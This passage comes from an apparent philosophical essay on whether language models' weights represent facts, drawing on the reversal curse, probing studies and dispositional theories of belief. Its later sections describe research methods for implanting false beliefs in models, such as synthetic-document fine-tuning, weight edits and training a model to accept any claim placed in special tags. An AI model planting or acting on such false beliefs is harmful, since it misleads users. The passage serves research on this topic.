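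They had GPT-4 invent the names and descriptions. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes, the researchers paired these at random, so that nothing in a model's earlier training would conflict with the pairs or give them away. One group of 30 facts always put the name first, and another group of 30 always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers also included a third group of facts in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be turned around. After training GPT-3 further on these sentences, they tested it with new prompts and counted exact answers:

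| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The results in the right-hand column are more surprising. For the facts with the name first, the researchers also checked whether the correct name had become even slightly more probable than one of the other invented names. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. Using more data, other training settings or a different model, Llama-7b, didn't help.

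Real facts showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, yielding 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent from each pair, it correctly named the child 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Llama models that hadn't been trained to avoid questions about private individuals had the same trouble, which suggests that such training doesn't explain GPT-4's failures. This experiment is less conclusive than the first, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences were in GPT-4's training data. The 33% may consist largely of facts that appeared there in both orders.

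A model like GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic. Cohen and colleagues' tests of ripple effects showed a similar gap between facts in the prompt and facts edited into the weights. Berglund and colleagues' experiment gives cleaner evidence of the gap because they used ordinary training instead of a calculated correction to a matrix.

### Weights that work in one direction

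Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", the correction makes B more probable after A, perhaps by altering the vector for A to include information about B. The correction does not depend on whether the model can later get from B to A.

We can see how this might work in a layer with four weights. Suppose it stores one pair, with the key $k=(1,0)$ standing for a name and the value $v=(0,1)$ for a description:

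$$W=vk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wk=v,\qquad Wv=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer returns the description when given the name, but returns nothing when given the description. Anyone who had the matrix could still swap its rows and columns and get the name from the description, because $W^{\top}v=k$. The single non-zero weight therefore contains enough information to go in either direction.

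A printed telephone directory has the same limitation. You can look up a person's number in seconds, but to find out whose number you have, you need to go through the book line by line. The directory still represents who has which number. A program could search GPT-3 in a similar way, by asking it about each of the 30 people in the name-first group and picking the one it described as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Judging by the 50% in the table, this would work for roughly half of those facts.

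The reversal curse doesn't show that the weights fail to represent the fact, but it does count against one kind of tacit knowledge. If the model had a causal common factor for the fact, in Evans and Davies's sense, that factor should help it answer both questions. GPT-3 seems instead to have acquired something that helps only when the name comes first, or only when the description does. MEMIT's edits also work in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues report that Roger Grosse and others reached a similar result by estimating how much individual training examples affect a model's output. Examples in the same order as the test had far more influence than examples in the reverse order, including in translation.

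This supports Ramsey's position. "If the prompt is about Daphne Barrington, mention the film" is a rule with a condition and a response, and we expect such rules to work in only one direction. The proposition that she directed the film has no such order, so a defender of representation has to add a claim about access to explain why the model can use it only when the prompt is about her. Such a claim is easy enough to add, as the directory shows, but the dispositional account doesn't need one.

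However, the one-way pattern varies between models, and training can reduce it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM got about 80% on one reversal test where Llama got 0%, and attributed the difference partly to how the two models were trained. GLM learns by filling in blanks as well as by continuing text, so it sometimes has to predict a name from the words after it. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

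Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because many facts appear only rarely even across the whole internet, and so perhaps in only one order. These remedies mostly work by training the network in both directions, so they don't show that it can infer one direction from the other.

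The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are from 2023 and don't measure how often newer models fail. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer is no longer a good test, because the paper made it famous and the answer probably appears many times in later models' training data. A model that writes out its reasoning could also find the answer by listing actors and recalling each one's mother until it reaches Pfeiffer.

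### Biographies that a model could only recite

Berglund and colleagues mostly gave a finished model some extra training, which may teach facts less thoroughly than the original training does. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Berglund and colleagues note that these models also failed completely to generalise in reverse.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found a failure unrelated to direction. Each invented person's biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. When training included only one version of each biography, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, whose biographies it had memorised just as well. It got hardly any answers right. When training had included several versions of each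 biography, with different wording and sentence order, it answered most of the questions correctly.

They examined the models with probes, which are simple programs that try to read a fact from the activations. After varied training, a probe could read someone's birthplace at the person's name. After training on a single version, it often could do so only later in the text, when the model was about to output the birthplace. In the second case, the cue for the fact was apparently the name together with the rest of the text up to that point, rather than the name alone.

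Even after training on varied wording, models that answered direct questions well did badly when they had to use a fact without first writing it down, for example to decide whether someone was born in an even-numbered month or which of two people came first on some attribute. They did much better if they had learned to write out the relevant facts before answering. The models could almost never name the person who had a given set of attributes.

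The model trained on single versions is much like Ryle's man with his list of road distances. It can recite the biography but can't answer a simple question about it. The fact must be in its weights in some form, because it could only have learned an invented birthplace from the biographies. But when the same kind of network was trained on varied text, it learned the same facts in a much more usable form. The answer to "Do language models know facts?" may therefore differ from fact to fact within a single model, depending on how often and in how many forms each one appeared in training.

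In 2024, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They ask how far this includes the "worldly knowledge" that people have, which is roughly the kind that depends on structured models of how things in the world are and behave. They expect a model to recover some of that structure when it helps enough with the model's tasks to justify the resources needed.

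On this view, it is unsurprising that a network learns to get from a name to a birthplace but not the reverse if its training texts rewarded only the first. The view also suggests that varied wording helps because a network that has to predict many versions of a biography benefits more from being able to reach a fact from the name alone. But the proposal is about what models know, and leaves open whether any structure they recover is in the weights or only in the activations that the weights produce.

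### What comes before R?

People also recall some things more easily in one direction. Berglund and colleagues mention that we recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and that psychologists have found backward recall harder in many experiments. If you ask people which letter comes before R, some will start at about L and recite until they reach R. They still know the order of the alphabet, but they use a forward routine to get at it.

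So needing a question in a certain form doesn't reliably show that someone has know-how instead of factual knowledge. But the comparison with people has limits. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than the others. A person who had learned about 30 invented directors and composers might be slow to recall Daphne Barrington's name, but she would probably pick it out of a list. Children also learn the alphabet by chanting it, which makes knowing it closer to a skill than knowing most facts is. We expect someone who knows who directed a film to be able to answer whether the question gives the film or the director.

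Know-how, in Ryle's sense, is flexible. A clever chess player can deal with positions she has never seen. A model that can recall a fact in only one direction doesn't have this kind of know-how in place of factual knowledge. Its response works only after the right opening words, which makes it more like the seal's trick. If Ryle is right that knowing a fact includes knowing how to use it, then GPT-3 fell short of both know-how and factual knowledge with its invented directors, as did Allen-Zhu and Li's model with its single-version biographies. Piccinini and Hetherington could also say that these models lacked part of the know-how that knowing a fact requires.

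If a model can reach the fact indirectly, without being given the answer from outside, poor access would be a better description. The model that had memorised single versions could, in principle, recite the whole biography and then read the birthplace off its own output, much as people recite the alphabet from L to reach Q. The model itself would be doing the reading, unlike a spring, whose sag only a mechanic can interpret. Ramsey could still reply, as he could about edited facts, that the weights only dispose the model to write that text.

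## Does a dispositional theory of belief remove the choice?

Ramsey's standard reply is that weights only dispose a model to answer in a certain way. The word "only" implies that belief takes more than dispositions. Dispositionalists about belief hold instead that believing the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is having the right pattern of dispositions, whatever internal structure produces them. If they are right, someone who says that a model is merely disposed to act as if the tower were in Paris may be attributing a belief to it.

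Representationalists about belief disagree. They hold that a believer needs an internal representation with the belief's content, and that this representation must play the right causal role in her thinking.

### Belief as a posture

The best-known dispositionalist today is probably Eric Schwitzgebel. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he points out that "attitude" once meant the posture of a figure in a statue or painting, and he thinks of a belief as a posture of the mind. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he lists three kinds of disposition that make up the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when you want a beer. Some are cognitive, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. Others are phenomenal (concerning experience), such as being apt to feel surprised if there is no beer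 in the fridge. Being ready to say "there's beer in the fridge" is only one of many such dispositions.

Each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people would regard as characteristic of someone who has it. A person has the belief if her dispositions match the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. The dispositions need to manifest only under normal conditions, so someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge still believes it while asleep.

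Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who enjoys parties, talks a lot and so on, and nobody expects to find a separate item in her head that makes her one. Traits come in degrees, and he thinks beliefs do too. In one of his examples, a mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she gets suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she would tell her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described everything she is disposed to do, feel and conclude, there is no further question about what she really believes.

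Schwitzgebel also imagines a woman called Andi. A future brain scanner finds a sentence in her head that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But if you asked her, she would guess three feet at most, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the truth. On his approach, Andi doesn't believe that giraffes are born six feet tall, whatever the scanner shows.

This approach makes some puzzling results about language models easier to describe. GPT-3 could often name Daphne Barrington's film but not the film's director, so it had some of the dispositions of someone who knows that she directed it and lacked others. A dispositionalist can describe the model this way without also asking whether it really knew.

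### A billion beliefs about beer

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalists face a "Problem of Causal Specification". Suppose Cynthia gets off the couch to fetch a beer. If a stored representation caused this, it should have some definite content, such as that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles of it, or that there is beer where her roommate usually puts it. If the possible contents vary in nine respects, with ten options for each, there are $10^9$ of them, and Cynthia would probably agree with any of them without working anything out. Schwitzgebel finds it absurd to think that a good enough brain scanner could show that exactly 37 of these sent her to the kitchen.

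The argument that networks like Network A have no beliefs assumed the opposite, that there is always a fact about which belief a person acted on. If Schwitzgebel is right, ordinary belief doesn't require this, and networks without separately stored propositions don't count against it. But his example is an easy case for his view, because Cynthia's candidate beliefs are nearly the same. Inspector Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are about different things, so it is more plausible that he relied on only one of them.

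A representationalist could reply that Cynthia has a single complex representation, something like a labelled map of the kitchen. Schwitzgebel answers that this gives up the idea that each belief has a representation with exactly that content. Saying instead that she believes whatever follows from the map would credit her with far too many beliefs. If the map contains a triangle, it follows that its angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who has never studied geometry needn't believe that. The map would also be too complicated to bring to mind all at once, so we would have to ask which part of it she used.

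These are good objections to the idea that the mind stores a separate sentence for each belief. They are much weaker against the idea that weights represent facts the way a JPEG file or a rail map does, because neither has a separate item for every sentence it makes true or false. We shouldn't expect a model to have one set of weights for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and another for "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France".

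### Playing cards and one-dollar lies

In 2018 the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum replied that psychologists have found regularities in how people acquire, store and change beliefs, and that only structured representations explain these. They also denied that in-between cases are a problem for representationalists, since the mother may have two contradictory beliefs, stored separately, and act on whichever is active at the time.

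Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give the example of a card-sorting task. People are quick and accurate when asked to make a pile of spades and clubs. They are slower and make more mistakes when asked for a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that people represent the two tasks differently, and the second representation contains negations, which take extra work. A dispositionalist who says that people given the second instruction are disposed to sort slowly restates the result without explaining it.

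In another experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When the experimenters flashed a "3" too briefly to notice, people responded faster to "8". Flashing an "8" didn't speed up their responses to "3". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this to show that unconscious inference depends on the logical form of representations.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a 1959 experiment in which people did a very boring task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell others it had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. On the usual explanation, they believed they were decent people and also that they had lied for no good reason. This conflict was uncomfortable, so they came to believe the task hadn't been so boring. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs must be states that can conflict with and change one another.

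The first two experiments are the better evidence for structure, but in both of them the experimenters had only just supplied the instruction or the sentence. These experiments show how people represent something they are currently using, and the closest equivalent in a language model is an activation. The 1959 experiment involves longer-lasting beliefs, such as the belief that one is a decent person. It suggests that those beliefs have effects, but not that they have parts arranged like the words of a sentence. So even if Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right about people, their evidence for structured representations doesn't carry over easily to weights.

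Another of their tests is hard to apply to models. They predict that people who have stored the belief that there are eight planets will confirm it faster than they confirm that there are fewer than 127, which they have to infer. A transformer puts every token through the same number of blocks, so it takes about as long to produce an inferred answer as a stored one. Researchers would have to look for a different sign of inference, such as whether the model needs to write out intermediate steps.

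Schwitzgebel can accept all of these findings because his claim is about what believing consists in, and he allows that stored representations may explain why people have their dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum respond that if representations do all the explaining, scientists ought to identify beliefs with those representations. That seems reasonable for a psychologist who wants to know how minds work, but less so for someone who wants to know whether Cynthia can be trusted to find the beer. Schwitzgebel conceded in an earlier blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), that he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers ever found the architectural structure that a person has if she believes, for instance, that her daughter is at school.

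### What does this leave open?

Dispositionalists deliberately define belief without reference to architecture. A dispositionalist could decide that a model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris after watching it answer questions, plan trips and correct other people's mistakes. As on Dennett's view, this would leave open whether the weights represent the fact.

Schwitzgebel rejects the view, which someone who thinks that weights represent might adopt, that a system has a stored representation whenever it has the right dispositions. He argues that a representationalist who is that liberal is really a dispositionalist using misleading language. One who makes specific claims about architecture is saying something more substantial, but those claims may be false. Ramsey makes much the same complaint about tacit representation. Both agree that having the right dispositions doesn't show that a system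 contains representations, although Schwitzgebel thinks it can be enough for belief.

So dispositionalism takes away one reason for wanting weights to represent, which is the fear that a model would otherwise have no beliefs.

It doesn't follow that language models have beliefs. In about 2023, Schwitzgebel told a reader of his blog that he was disinclined to think ChatGPT had beliefs. He thought it probably needed to be more consistent, which might require it to model the world and not only language, and he doubted that it had conscious experiences. He added that people may be more like ChatGPT than we normally assume. Newer models could overcome the first doubt by behaving more consistently. But a system without conscious experiences can't be disposed to feel surprised, however well it behaves. A dispositionalist then has to decide whether matching the rest of the stereotype is enough for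 belief.

### Training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to measure how deeply a model believes something that researchers have put into it. They tested three things:

- Generality: does the model use the claim in tasks that are only indirectly related to it?
- Robustness: does it stick to the claim when challenged?
- Internal similarity: are its activations for the claim like those for things it already knew?

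The first two are about dispositions, and the third is about what is going on inside the model.

They used 24 false claims. Some were absurd, for instance that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible, such as a made-up political event dated after the model's training data ended. They tried three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to believe each claim. One was a persuasive instruction placed before the conversation, the best of 20 they tested. Another was AlphaEdit, a newer method that, like ROME, calculates a correction to the weights. The third was further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the claim as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages.

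One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. The models with instructions and the models trained on documents mostly used the false claims in such tasks, except for the absurd ones, while the edited models mostly didn't.

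The two methods that had worked differed in how well the false claim held up when challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue with them over four turns. Models that had only been given an instruction often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was absurd. A Qwen3-32B model trained on documents was also about as likely to stick to a false claim after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after none.

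The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is much like the case of the mother and her son. Schwitzgebel could say that the model partly believed the law, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that it had stored two contradictory representations and used one for the problems and the other for the criticism. We can't tell from the experiment which description is better.

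The variety of the documents also mattered. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but they were much worse at using the claim elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, too, could use what they had memorised only after training on varied text. The rank of the weight changes seems to have mattered less. Training limited to rank-one changes worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten, so rank alone can't explain why ROME's edits are shallow.

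Some experiments of this kind have been less successful. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions, but not their behavior in other tasks. These topics are more open to opinion than plain facts are, which may partly explain the difference.

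### Can a probe find the false belief?

To measure internal similarity, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. For most kinds of claim, the probes tended to classify the false version as true and the true version as false. This happened whether the claims were implanted through instructions or through training on documents, even though the models given instructions abandoned the claims easily.

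A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. Most of the implanted falsehoods were now detectable. But when the researchers had implanted the falsehoods by training the model on documents, the probes missed all of those about events after the original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

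Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't mean disbelief. Their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that. For a dispositionalist, a difference in activations matters only if it affects what the model would do, conclude or feel. It matters more directly to a representationalist, though these probes read activations rather than weights.

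### Answers that a model never gives

Internal measurements can also suggest that a model knows more than it says. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues studied this in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and measured knowledge as

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

The study measured the model's knowledge using two sets of scores. External scores came from the probabilities the model gave to its possible outputs, and internal scores came from a classifier trained on its activations. Suppose a question has one correct answer and ten incorrect ones. If the external scores rank the correct answer above five of the incorrect ones, external knowledge is 0.5. If the internal scores rank it above seven, internal knowledge is 0.7, which is 40% higher. The average gap across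 the three models tested was also 40%. In some cases the internal scores ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, yet the model didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

Such a model has almost no tendency to give the right answer, so we may doubt that it believes that answer. But Schwitzgebel distinguishes tendencies from capacities, and suggests that knowledge may be more a matter of capacity. Someone who can't recall an actor's name but would recognise it at once has such a capacity, and most of us would say that she sort of knows the name. We could say the same of the model if it would pick the right answer from a list, or reject a wrong one.

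The classifier's success does not by itself show that the model has such a capacity, because the researchers built the classifier and it is not part of the model. The difference in activations would count as one of the model's cognitive dispositions only if it affected something the model does later.

### Four standards for an inner state

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein make this kind of use one of their requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They ask what would make an internal representation in a language model count as belief-like, and propose four criteria:

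- Accuracy: it should generally be right about matters that the model is in a position to know.
- Coherence: if it marks a statement as true, it should mark the statement's negation as false, and so on.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

These standards can lead to a different verdict from Schwitzgebel's. A model might talk and reason about the Eiffel Tower exactly as a knowledgeable person would, but handle truth quite differently for landmarks than for chemistry. It would fail the uniformity standard, though a dispositionalist would have no reason to care about that difference.

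The probes in *Believe It or Not* tested accuracy and uniformity, since they had to work on topics they hadn't been trained on, but they didn't test use. To test use, researchers would have to change the activations along the direction a probe had found and see whether the model's answers and actions changed to match. The criterion of use also partly meets Ramsey's demand that a representation do a job. But the representations that researchers can test in this way are mostly activations, and how to apply the four criteria to weights is less obvious. Before we could ask whether a matrix is accurate about the Eiffel Tower, we would have to decide which part of it is about the tower.

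### Believing something that isn't in the weights

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) describe a model for which the question about belief and the question about weights seem to have different answers. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed between special tags at the start of its prompt, so they wrote about 10,000 false claims, generated documents that took each one for granted, and trained Qwen3-8B to produce the documents after seeing the claim in the tags. They then put new claims in the tags, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

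A response counted as showing belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of such responses was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model abandoned a claim more readily when challenged than models trained on documents about that specific claim did.

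The researchers also translated the model's middle-layer activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the tags held a false claim than when there was no claim. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely when the tags held a false claim as when they held a true one.

Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes, and that behaviour can't show whether it really does or has just learned to go along with the tags. A dispositionalist would say that these two cases differ only if the model's dispositions differ. For example, a model that is just going along might drop the claim under pressure, or avoid relying on it when something important is at stake, and researchers can test for both.

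Suppose the model does believe, for the length of a conversation, that New York is the capital of Canada. Its weights can't represent this, because nothing in its training taught it the claim. They dispose it to treat whatever is in the tags as true, and the claim comes from the prompt. The opposite also seems possible. Deeb and Roger's unlearned models no longer tended to give the answers they had once learned, although most of the information was still in their weights. If weights represent facts, those weights may still have represented facts that the models, by Schwitzgebel's standard, no longer fully believed.
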